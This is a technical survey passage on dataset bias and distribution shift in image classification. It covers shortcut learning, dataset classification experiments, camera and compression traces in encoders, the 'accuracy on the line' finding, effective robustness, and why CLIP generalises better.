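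Suppose a collection has two parts of equal size, with no tasks or camera views in common. Within each part, the task *u* and the view *v* are independent. The view still reveals which part an episode comes from, and this provides exactly one bit of information about the task. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average entropy of *u* and *v*:

2*I*(*u*, *v*)/(*H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*)) = 4/(*C* + 4)

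Here *C* is the sum of the entropies of the tasks and views within each part, in bits. With one task and one view per part, *C* is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the view determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common views per part, *C* is 8 and the ratio is a third. More variety makes the shortcut a smaller share of what the robot has to learn, but the view still provides one bit of information about the task. To reduce that information, the two parts must share some tasks or views.

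A small experiment with a real robot arm fits this account. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a robot-control model, on two instructions, each recorded from a different camera position. When they swapped the camera positions, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials and often carried out the wrong instruction. They then added recordings of a third object seen from both positions. Success on the swapped pairs rose to 75% and the wrong-instruction errors disappeared, although no recording showed either original task from the other camera position. Adding computer-generated views from the other position raised success from 20% to 55%.

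Adding variety to the training data can also make transfer worse. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera views from two to ten but gave each task its own view. Success on new pairings of view and task fell to zero because the view now identified the exact task.

Xing and colleagues showed experimentally that fragmented collections can create shortcuts, even in a model already trained on large amounts of robot data. They did not establish how much of the failure of models trained on Open X-Embodiment comes from such shortcuts. They also did not identify the particular shortcuts those models use, and their real-world tests were small.

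### The data or the algorithm?

As Torralba and Efros noted, no algorithm can learn the side view of a car from rear views alone. But with many shortcuts, the training images contain the necessary information and the model doesn't use it. In the star-and-moon experiment, the network learned to classify objects by their position, even though every picture showed their shape.

A different algorithm could have learned something else from the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have relied on position. But the pictures don't establish that shape is the right rule, and if the task had been to recognise positions, the convolutional network would have been the wrong choice. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that data can't replace assumptions about which rule is intended. These assumptions come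 partly from the network's structure and partly from the training method, which favours simple rules and does little to make a network learn other cues once a simple one works. For example, many networks recognise objects mostly by texture, so they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

The algorithm is less clearly at fault in the hospital example. Unless the lungs alone are enough to determine every diagnosis, knowing the hospital lowers the loss on the pooled data, so a better learner would use that cue more effectively. Avoiding this requires different data, a different training goal, or someone to specify which cue to ignore. Xiao and colleagues changed the data by training a network on objects with random backgrounds. It was 17.3 points more accurate on such images than a network trained on the originals, but less accurate on ordinary photographs. They could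 do this because they already suspected that networks relied on the background, whereas nobody had told the COVID-19 researchers to check the position of the shoulders.

Some shortcuts would remain even in a perfectly representative dataset. Most cows stand on grass, so grass would still help a model identify them. Beery and colleagues show that a commercial recognition service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but did not include "cow" among its top five labels for a cow on a beach. A model with this fault can still score well on average because cows on beaches are rare. Correcting the fault means deciding to give unusual cases more weight than their frequency in the world would give them.

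## Telling which dataset an image came from

A model can use a dataset's peculiarities as a shortcut only if it can detect them in an image. Researchers test this with dataset classification. They mix images from several datasets, train a classifier to predict which dataset each image came from, and measure its accuracy on held-out images. Neural networks do this so well that researchers now disagree about whether they detect what the pictures show or traces left by saving and resizing the files.

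### What the test measures

If two datasets are random samples from the same distribution, each held-out image is equally likely to have come from either, so no classifier can beat chance. If the distributions differ, the best possible classifier assigns every image to the dataset in which it is most probable. With equal numbers of images from *K* datasets, its accuracy is

(1/*K*) · Σ max over *i* of *pᵢ*(*x*)

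where the sum runs over all possible images *x*. For two datasets, this equals ½ + ½*T*, where *T* is the total variation distance. To find *T*, take any group of images and compare the share of each dataset that falls in the group. The largest difference over all possible groups is *T*. In the earlier pet example, rare views make up 10% of the source and 60% of the target, so *T* is 0.5 and the best accuracy is 75%.

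The divergence term in the bound on target error comes from a classifier that predicts which dataset an image came from. An imperfect classifier underestimates both that term and *T*, and both reflect any detectable difference between the datasets, even one that has no effect on recognition.

### From 39% to 85%

Torralba and Efros introduced the test in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a linear support vector machine on 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets and tested it on 300 others from each. The classifier reached 39% accuracy with the best of four hand-designed image descriptions, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. It often confused Caltech-101 with its successor Caltech-256, and it confused datasets of whole scenes mostly with each other.

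Much of this is unsurprising, because some datasets were meant to show city streets and others countryside or single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cars cropped from five datasets. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% by chance, so the datasets differed even in how they showed the same kind of object.

Liu and He ran the test again in 2024 on much larger and more varied collections. They trained a network of 27 million parameters on a million images from each of YFCC, CC and DataComp. It identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Even a network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

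They also tried all twenty ways of choosing three collections from six. Accuracy was above 80% for sixteen of them. The other four, at 62.8% to 72.1%, are the only ones that include both DataComp and LAION. A network that always recognised the third collection but could only guess between those two would score 66.7%, so the networks could apparently barely tell them apart. Liu and He point out that both collections come from Common Crawl and that their makers used CLIP to select images that match their captions.

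People find the task much harder. Twenty machine-learning researchers each classified 100 images from YFCC, CC and DataComp. They had no time limit and could browse labelled examples as they worked. Their average accuracy was 45.4%, and only two got more than half right. Those who had worked in computer vision did no better than the rest. Some of the patterns the participants reported, such as people and scenery in YFCC and white backgrounds in DataComp, were real but weak clues.

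A control experiment confirmed that the networks had found real differences between the collections. Liu and He drew three "pseudo-datasets" at random from YFCC alone. With up to 10,000 images in each, a network could memorise which set each training image came from, but its accuracy on held-out images was still about 33%. With 100,000 in each, it could not even memorise the training images. On the real collections, held-out accuracy rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training images per collection to 84.7% with a million.

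This rules out memorisation, but it does not show that the network relies on what the pictures depict. A compression trace shared by all of DataComp would also help it classify held-out images. Liu and He tried to exclude such traces by damaging all the training and test images, and they trained a new network for each kind of damage. Accuracy was 80.2% with strong colour changes, 78.1% with blur, 75.1% with heavy noise and 68.4% when they reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that networks use more than low-level signatures.

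They also found that a network trained only to name datasets had learned features useful for recognising objects. A linear classifier on these features reached 27.7% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights, so the network had learned more than a compression trace. Naming datasets is still a poor way to learn about objects, because features from a good self-supervised method (one that trains without labels) reached 76.7%.

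### Stripping the images down

To find out which differences matter, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the information from the images and trained a new classifier on what was left. They used the same three collections but trained for less time, so accuracy on unaltered images was 82.0%. Chance is again 33.3%.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 82.0% |
| Only fine detail (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
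| Image compressed and rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects, without their names | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Only coarse structure (low frequencies) | 70.4% |
| Map of which of 150 classes each pixel belongs to | 69.8% |
| Paragraph-long caption | 66.1% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Boxes marked with object names | 61.9% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
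| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

The caption results are the best evidence that content matters. A model called LLaVA generated the captions from the images, and the classifier received only the text, which can't contain traces of compression or resizing. A poor-quality picture might produce a vaguer caption, but this seems unlikely to explain an accuracy of nearly twice chance. An even simpler classifier, given only a list of the objects another model had detected in each image, reached about 52%.

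Outlines and distances gave higher accuracy than captions or object names, so the datasets seem to differ in the layout of their pictures as well as in their subjects. DataComp has the fewest kinds of object per image. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because its makers kept images that resembled ImageNet's, which tend to show one central object.

Technical traces could explain other results just as well. When Zeng and colleagues cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffled them, accuracy stayed close to 82%. A square that small shows little of a scene, but it can show how sharp the image is. They took the small loss in accuracy from the autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and reconstructs it, as a sign that low-level differences matter less than content. But the autoencoder is meant to reproduce its input, so a blurry picture presumably stays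 blurry, and the classifier could still use the blur.

The accuracies also can't be added up or turned into shares of the total, because outlines, captions and object names contain overlapping information. For example, an outline of a car also shows that the image contains a car.

### Traces of the original size

Images in these collections vary in size, but software resizes them before they reach the network, so Liu and He argued that their networks couldn't directly use differences in resolution. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) reply in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that resizing leaves traces of the original size. To enlarge a picture from 100 pixels across to 224, software fills the gaps with blends of neighbouring pixels, which makes the result smooth. A picture shrunk from 640 pixels has sharper detail. Most of the images around 100 pixels across are from DataComp, while CC is the most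 common source of images at 640.

They trained three types of network on the same task, reaching 84% to 87% accuracy, and then tested them on computer-generated textures that depict nothing. Of 1,000 textures 100 pixels across, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. Of 1,000 textures 640 pixels across, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. Image size affected the networks' choices, but they had to choose a collection for pictures unlike anything they had trained on, so this doesn't show how much size matters when a photograph also has recognisable content.

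Saleknia and Sabokrou ran two further experiments on real images. In one, they shrank every image to 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 to make the resizing traces more alike. In the other, they shrank each image to 224 pixels, enlarged it back to its original size, and took the difference between the result and the original. They trained the networks only on this residual, which contains whatever the resizing destroyed.

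| Network | Ordinary images | Two-step resizing | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 84.2% | 70.9% | 88.5% |
| MViTv2 | 86.5% | 68.4% | 89.4% |
| EfficientViT | 85.0% | 71.6% | 88.9% |

Two-step resizing lowers accuracy from about 85% to about 70%, but this 15-point drop doesn't measure exactly how much the resizing traces contributed. Shrinking an image to 112 pixels also discards three quarters of the pixels in the usual input, along with details such as small print. Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge that some traces survive, so the remaining 70% can't be attributed entirely to content. The drop may also depend on the amount of training data. In Liu and He's corruption tests, a network trained on a hundred times as many images still reached 78.4% on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

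The residuals also retain some of the images' content. Subtracting a blurred copy of an image is a common way to isolate its fine detail, so a residual still shows edges and lettering. The high accuracy therefore shows that fine detail and resizing traces together are enough to identify the collection, but not that the traces alone are enough.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also suggest that more training images help because a larger sample gives the network a better estimate of each collection's range of image sizes. Their plots are evidence against this, because 2,000 images already reproduce CC's range almost perfectly, while Liu and He's networks were still improving between 100,000 and a million images. A network might need that many images to learn to infer size from faint traces, but neither paper tests this.

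### What clustering can miss

Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that any classifier trained on dataset labels will learn to rely on some trace of the source dataset, and that if one trace is removed, it will rely on another. They propose a measure that uses no dataset labels in training. DINOv2, a network trained without labels on 142 million images, turns each image into a list of features, which another program reduces to 20 numbers. K-means then sorts the images into three groups so that each image is as close as possible to its group's average. Finally, they match the groups to the three datasets in whichever way gives the highest accuracy.

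That accuracy is 46.95%, which Saleknia and Sabokrou call close to chance. They conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the supervised tests suggest. A larger version of DINOv2 did no better, at 46.0%. The same procedure reached 82% on CIFAR-10's ten classes and 84% on pet breeds, so it can detect some kinds of differences in content.

K-means finds the groups that account for the most variation, which need not be the datasets. Suppose each image has two features. The first is 5 for pictures of people and −5 for pictures of objects, and each dataset has equal numbers of both. The second is 1 for daylight and −1 for artificial light, and all the pictures in dataset A were taken in daylight and all those in B under artificial light. If the images are grouped by subject, the average squared distance from an image to the centre of its group is 1. If they are grouped by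 light, it is 25. K-means minimises this distance, so it groups the images by subject, and its groups match the datasets for only half the images, even though the light feature identifies the dataset perfectly.

CIFAR-10 and the pet breeds are easier cases because their labels name the main thing in each picture. A better check would use two collections with the same subjects and a known, modest difference in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried between two and ten groups and found that the groups matched the collections poorly at every number, but ten groups is very few for web images.

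A linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features, known as a linear probe, identified the collection 66.9% of the time. The features therefore contain much more information about the source than clustering recovers. Some of this information is unrelated to what the images depict. In another experiment, they used software to sharpen and enlarge DataComp images without changing their content. The linear probe distinguished the new versions from the originals with 76.6% accuracy, while clustering reached 50.01%, about the 50% expected by chance.

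Saleknia and Sabokrou take this as evidence that clustering ignores technical traces. It also shows that clustering can score at chance even when the features contain a consistent difference, and the same could happen with differences in content. The 47% is therefore better read as a sign that the features do not group mainly by collection than as an upper limit on how much the collections differ in content.

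Saleknia and Sabokrou did find differences in content among the images that clustering placed correctly. CLIP matched about 85% of these to the expected theme: people and interiors for CC, products and graphics for DataComp, and outdoor views for YFCC. But they had chosen the themes by looking at correctly clustered images, so a good match was likely. It is more convincing that the themes agree with those Zeng and colleagues found in captions.

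Saleknia and Sabokrou make a strong case that the 84.7% accuracy overstates how much these collections differ in content, and that blur, noise and colour changes were not enough to rule out technical traces. The case that the content differs little is much weaker, because captions alone are enough to identify the dataset with 64% to 66% accuracy.

### Camera and compression traces in encoders

Technical traces also affect models not trained to tell datasets apart. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, which are networks that turn images into features. They altered ImageNet images in ways that people often can't see, then trained a linear classifier to identify the alteration from an encoder's features. With encoders trained on image–text pairs, such as CLIP, the classifier could identify which of six levels of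 JPEG compression an image had, or which of three levels of sharpening or resizing, with over 80% accuracy. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least of this information.

The features also contain information about the camera's maker. Ramos and colleagues covered 95% of each Flickr photograph, leaving only a border, so that almost none of the subject was visible. They used different photographers for training and testing. The linear classifier identified the camera's maker more than 20% of the time for every encoder trained on image–text pairs, and over 30% of the time for some. Random guessing among the nine makers would be correct 11% of the time.

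To find out whether these traces affect recognition, they classified each test image by the labels of the training images with the most similar features. They then controlled which training images had the same processing as the test image:

- When only images of the correct class shared it, the trace helped.
- When only images of the wrong classes shared it, accuracy fell sharply for some encoders, especially with JPEG compression.
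- When processing was assigned at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below the level with identical processing throughout.

The damage therefore depends on whether the trace correlates with the label. The first two arrangements are artificial, since Ramos and colleagues built a separate training set for each test image. But the early COVID-19 collections nearly matched them, because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources.

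A test with real cameras found a similar effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each encoder to match a query picture to the other camera's picture of the same subject. One encoder was almost always right when the wrong pictures came from the other type of camera, but it was right less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type as the query.

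They suspect that self-supervised encoders retain less because their training uses heavily cropped and recoloured copies of each image. In a smaller experiment, adding such alterations to the training of an image–text model reduced the traces. They could not establish the cause for the large published encoders, because these are expensive to retrain and were often trained on private data.

### Separability and accuracy

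How easily a classifier separates two datasets does put a limit on how far accuracy can drop between them, provided that the same image would get the same label in both. The images that a model labels correctly form a group, and the shares of the two datasets that fall in any group differ by at most *T*. If the best possible dataset classifier has accuracy *a*, then

drop ≤ *T* = 2*a* − 1

In the pet example, *a* is 75%, so the drop can't exceed 50 points, and it is actually 17.5 points. If the only difference is a harmless trace, *a* can be 100% even though the drop is zero.

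The accuracy drop between ImageNet and its copy ImageNetV2 is also well below the limit. Liu and He trained a network to tell the two datasets apart with 81.8% accuracy, which would allow a drop of 64 points or more, but Recht and colleagues measured a drop of 11 to 14 points. Liu and He did not identify which differences their network had detected. Some may be technical, since the two sets were collected years apart and websites change how they process images.

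By the formula, accuracy can drop 10 points even when the best classifier identifies an image's dataset correctly only 55% of the time. CIFAR-10 and its copy, CIFAR-10.1, seem to combine a large drop with datasets that are hard to tell apart. Recht and colleagues trained networks to distinguish the two test sets, and the best reached 53.1%, which is not reliably different from chance. If no classifier could do better, accuracy on the copy could fall by at most 6.2 points. But ResNet-110 lost 8.3 points and the weakest model in the earlier table lost 12.5, so either the labels differ or a better classifier is possible. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the networks had only 1,600 training images from each set.

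Statistical tests on groups of images can detect differences too small to identify the source of a single image. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) compared the features of 1,500 CIFAR-10.1 images with those of 8,500 CIFAR-10 test images, and most versions of its test found a difference of more than ten standard deviations. For 1,500 synthetic images from a model trained on CIFAR-10, the difference was only about 2.3 standard deviations. Recht and colleagues' near-chance result was therefore not evidence that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 have the same distribution.

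Separability can still be a rough guide to which datasets will transfer well. DataComp and LAION are hard to tell apart, and on either dataset, a model trained on the other has almost as low a contrastive loss as a model trained on that dataset itself. But accuracy can differ widely between test sets that are similarly far from the training data. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) meas ​ures this with the Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and spread of features. It describes two shifted test sets at almost the same distance from the training data (223.36 and 224.04), with accuracy of 61% on one and 47% on the other. *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2022) reports an accuracy gap of about 15% between artworks and photographs at a similar distance from the training images.

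## Whether better models and larger datasets close the gap

A model's accuracy on ImageNet's original test set almost determines its accuracy on the copy, ImageNetV2. If the same holds for other pairs of datasets, researchers can improve accuracy on unfamiliar images just by improving it on familiar ones. A gap between the two scores could still remain, so researchers also need to know whether any change to the model or training data shrinks it.

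### Accuracy on the line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Many conditions used images altered by software, for example with added noise or blur. The others used unaltered photographs and video frames, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet's photographs of household objects. For each condition, the researchers compared every model's accuracy on the ordinary test set with its accuracy under that condition. They fitted a line to the accuracies of 78 standard models, which were trained only on ImageNet's usual training set with no special measure to make them robust.

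Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line on ordinary axes can't fit over the whole range. Taori and colleagues therefore plotted the logit of each accuracy, log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% much as the probit does. The line accounted for practically all the variation between standard models on ImageNetV2 (*r*² = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet (0.95). The fit was looser (0.83) on YTBB-Robust, a small set of video frames whose categories don't match ImageNet's well.

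Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the test to more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. They used probit axes. These are some of their results:

| Source | Target | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Its copy, CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, images from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
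| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 (worst region) | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, models pre-trained on ImageNet | New camera sites | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New camera sites | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size or settings, stopping its training early, or training it on 1% to 80% of the images changed its accuracy on both the original test set and a different one, but the linear relationship between the two accuracies stayed the same. More images from the same source therefore raise both accuracies without changing the relationship between them.

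How much the gap shrinks along such a line depends on the scale used to measure accuracy. ImageNet models lose about 0.35 on the probit scale when tested on ImageNetV2. If that loss stayed constant, a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet would score 69% on ImageNetV2, one with 90% would score 82%, and one with 99% would score 98%. Better models would close the gap in percentage points, but only as their ImageNet accuracy approached 100%.

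A high *R*² is also less informative for comparing two strong models than it seems. It measures the fit across models ranging from very weak to very strong, and two strong models with the same source accuracy can still differ by a point or two on the target, which is often the size of the improvement reported for a new method.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues used the line as a baseline for judging robustness. Suppose model A scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both but loses 14 points, while A loses 5. Ranking the models by shifted accuracy alone would reward B for being a better model in general, while ranking them by the drop alone would favor A even though B is more useful.

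Let β(*x*) be the shifted accuracy that the line gives for a standard model with ordinary accuracy *x*. The effective robustness of a model *f* is

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

where acc₁ and acc₂ are its accuracies on the ordinary and shifted test sets. If β(80%) is 68% and β(90%) is 79%, A has an effective robustness of 7 points and B of −3.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice, because a method that lowers ordinary accuracy also lowers the baseline. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method brings about:

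τ(*f′*) = acc₂(*f′*) − acc₂(*f*)

Here *f′* is the model after the intervention and *f* is the same model before it. Results with adversarial training, which prepares a network for tiny malicious changes to the pixels, show why both measures are needed. On the ImageNet-Vid-Robust video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for models based on ResNet-50, the average relative robustness was −8.5 points, so the ordinary ResNet-50 got more of the shifted frames right.

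On new datasets of unaltered photographs, most methods designed for robustness left models close to the line. The main exceptions were some of the 30 models trained on much more data, but even their gains were small. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and models trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. Noisy Student, which used 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with a baseline loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23.

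Taori and colleagues also trained some networks on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet's images, and others on a subset of its classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. This agrees with Miller and colleagues' findings on CIFAR-10 and suggests that extra data helps when it contains other kinds of image. The results on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 ImageNet classes as paintings, sculptures and other renditions, also support this. Extra data gave an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points there, plausibly because large web collections contain many such pictures and ImageNet's training set has few.

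The shape of the baseline depends on how researchers built the shifted test set. For ImageNet-A, they kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it. Above that level, each point of accuracy gained on ImageNet comes with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A newer model can therefore improve greatly on ImageNet-A while improving little on ImageNetV2.

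### Why a line might appear

The bound by Ben-David and colleagues limits how far target error can rise above source error, but it doesn't imply that models will fall on a line. Miller and colleagues gave a simple case in which they do. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and an image has *d* features with mean *y*μ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

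In the target, the mean changes to *y*(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise changes to γσ. (This β is a constant and has nothing to do with the baseline above.) Substituting these into the formula for accuracy gives

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and a random direction, which is typically about 1/√*d*. With 100,000 features, it is about 0.003, so every classifier falls almost exactly on a line of slope α/γ, regardless of how it was trained.

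The argument holds only if θ is independent of Δ and the noise keeps the same shape. A model pre-trained on data that contains information about Δ can end up above the line. To test the noise condition, Miller and colleagues added two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images. *R*² was 0.44 with noise of equal strength in every direction and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images.

That experiment supports the account, but only for artificial noise. The line in this two-class model also passes through 50% on both axes, so the model doesn't reproduce the nearly constant probit loss on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues' idea that the new images are uniformly harder fits that case better.

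### When better source accuracy comes with worse target accuracy

Higher accuracy on the source dataset does not guarantee higher accuracy on the target. Suppose an object's shape correctly identifies it in 80% of images in both datasets, while the background does so in 90% of source images but only 30% of target images. A model that relies on background for a randomly chosen fraction *q* of images, and on shape for the rest, has an accuracy of (80 + 10*q*)% on the source and (80 − 50*q*)% on the target. As *q* increases, target accuracy falls by five points for every point that source accuracy rises.

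Miller and colleagues found one dataset of real images with no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Camelyon17 contains small patches of tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour. Models that were right 95% of the time on patches from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital.

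In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. They used ten random seeds for each setting, which produced 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, the classifiers with higher source accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital.

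The differences in source accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers, with a penalty when classifiers in a set relied on the same features. Source accuracy varied much more among these classifiers. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with source accuracy up to a point and then fell. When the researchers instead pooled the ten networks and kept only ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, the falling pattern disappeared and the plot became a vertical band. They argue that earlier studies missed inverse relations because those studies compared many architectures but only one stage of training.

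They report inverse relations on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the bird. Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. For each training run, they compared the pass with the highest source accuracy to the pass with the highest target accuracy and described a clear trade-off. By definition, the first pass can't have lower source accuracy or higher target accuracy than the second, so random variation alone would produce some trade-off. The Camelyon17 results don't depend on this comparison.

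Wrong labels can also reverse the relation between source and target accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy training data and nuisance features, which carry no real information about the label, can together be enough to make the correlation negative. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use something other than the object, and relying on that may cause errors on other data. They also proved a lower bound on the target error of linear classifiers under these conditions.

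A developer who picks the model with the best held-out source accuracy will usually do well on the target, but on a dataset like Camelyon17 she may reject the model that would have done best there. She can't tell which case she is in without some labelled target images.

### What the line can hide

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line points to a weakness in the tests, although many people read it as a sign that shortcuts do little harm in practice. If a target broke a harmful shortcut, models that relied on it more would gain accuracy on the source and lose accuracy on the target, as in the background example. A strong rising line therefore suggests that the target leaves the shortcuts intact. They show that most of the leading benchmarks for methods meant to remove shortcuts have such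 a line, and conclude that these benchmarks can't show whether the methods work.

This explains why ordinary training often beats specialised methods on those benchmarks. A developer whose real target resembles the benchmark can still use the line to predict accuracy, but good results on one shift aren't evidence about a shift that breaks different cues. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen similarly criticises the assumption that training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

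Average accuracy on the target dataset can also rise with source accuracy while accuracy on many of the target images falls. Suppose one model scores 10 points higher than another on the source dataset. On the target dataset, it scores 2 points lower on 60% of the images and 18 points higher on the other 40%. Its average target accuracy is 6 points higher, and anyone who looks only at that average will miss the drop on most of the images.

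Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups with an algorithm called OODSelect, which selects target images on which models with higher source accuracy tend to have lower target accuracy. In widely used benchmarks, the selected images sometimes made up more than half of the target test set. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes an example from the study in which chest X-ray models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

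An algorithm that searches freely for a negative relation will find some images that show one by chance, so a large group is not enough to show that the problem is real. The evidence is more convincing when the images share something recognisable, such as a disease, and Salaudeen and colleagues report that their groups are semantically coherent. A hospital could check a group like the pleural patients without the algorithm.

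### CLIP and the 2019 line

CLIP broke the pattern that Taori and colleagues had found in 2020. It can classify images zero-shot (without any training on the task) by picking the class whose short description matches the image best. Li, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *GRPO-TTA*, list results for ViT-B/16, a medium-sized version of CLIP. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted in 2019 gives a prediction for each one:

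| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 2019 line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 66.7% | 60.9% | 53.9% | +7.0 |
| CLIP with prompt tuning on ImageNet (CoOp) | 71.5% | 64.2% | 59.2% | +5.0 |

For the first row, the prediction is 1.11 × 66.7 − 20.2 = 53.9 (to within rounding). Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy drops 5.9 points between the two test sets, compared with 11 to 14 points for the 2019 models.

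Prompt tuning replaces the fixed words around each class name, such as "a photo of a", with numbers learned from a few labelled images. It raised accuracy by 4.8 points on ImageNet and 3.3 on ImageNetV2, so its relative robustness is positive, but its effective robustness fell by 2 points. Some fine-tuning methods try to raise accuracy without losing effective robustness.

Other ways of adapting CLIP also move it roughly parallel to the line. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods that adjust the model or its predictions to incoming test images without using labels. The best reached 64.0% on ImageNetV2. By the 2019 formula, all 23 were between 4.6 and 7.6 points above the line, compared with 7.0 for unadapted CLIP.

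Published scores are hard to compare across papers. Huang and colleagues report 61.5% on ImageNetV2 for the RLCF method, while Li and colleagues, using their own settings, report 67.6%. This 6.1-point difference is almost as large as CLIP's advantage over the line.

A deeper problem with reading the 7 points as robustness is that Recht and colleagues fitted the line to models trained on ImageNet, whereas for zero-shot CLIP both test sets are targets. CLIP's 5.9-point loss is therefore closer to a measure of how much the two sets differ in difficulty, while an ImageNet model's loss also reflects what it learned about ImageNet's peculiarities. On this reading, CLIP could sit above the line without being unusually good on ImageNetV2, because it lacks the advantage that the other models get on ImageNet from training on it.

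Labelling adds to this, because networks trained on ImageNet have learned its annotators' habits and some of their mistakes. Suppose not having learned these habits lowers CLIP's score by 5 points on ImageNet but only 2 on ImageNetV2, where the annotations are newer. Its predicted score on ImageNetV2 would then be 5.6 points too low and its actual score 2 points too low, so labelling alone would account for 3.6 of the 7 points. Nobody has measured either effect for CLIP, so the 5 and 2 are only illustrative.

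Miller and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether models do better on the dataset they were trained on. CIFAR-10's classes also occur in ImageNet, so an ImageNet model can classify CIFAR-10 images without training on them. At the same CIFAR-10 accuracy, these models were more accurate on CIFAR-10's copy than models trained on CIFAR-10, but they still did worse on the copy than on CIFAR-10 itself. Miller and colleagues conclude that the usual drop comes partly from training on the source and partly from harder images in the copy. Two CLIP models had only a slight advantage over the models trained on CIFAR-10, so they were less robust by this measure than the ImageNet models.

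Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) proposed a broader correction in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They predicted accuracy on shifted data from accuracy on several test sets that together represent what the compared models trained on, rather than from ImageNet accuracy alone. With this correction, the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models became much smaller. This is a good reason to distrust the exact size of the 7 points, although the measured advantage now also depends on the choice of test sets.

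### What makes image–text models different

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in the number and origin of its training images, its use of text in place of class labels, and its loss function. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang and colleagues tested which of these differences makes CLIP more robust. They recovered the original Flickr text for a large part of ImageNet, so they could train one model on class labels and another on text with the same images. Switching to text added little or no robustness, but switching from ImageNet's images to YFCC's made a substantial difference. They also ruled out training set size and the contrastive loss, and concluded that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the choice of training images.

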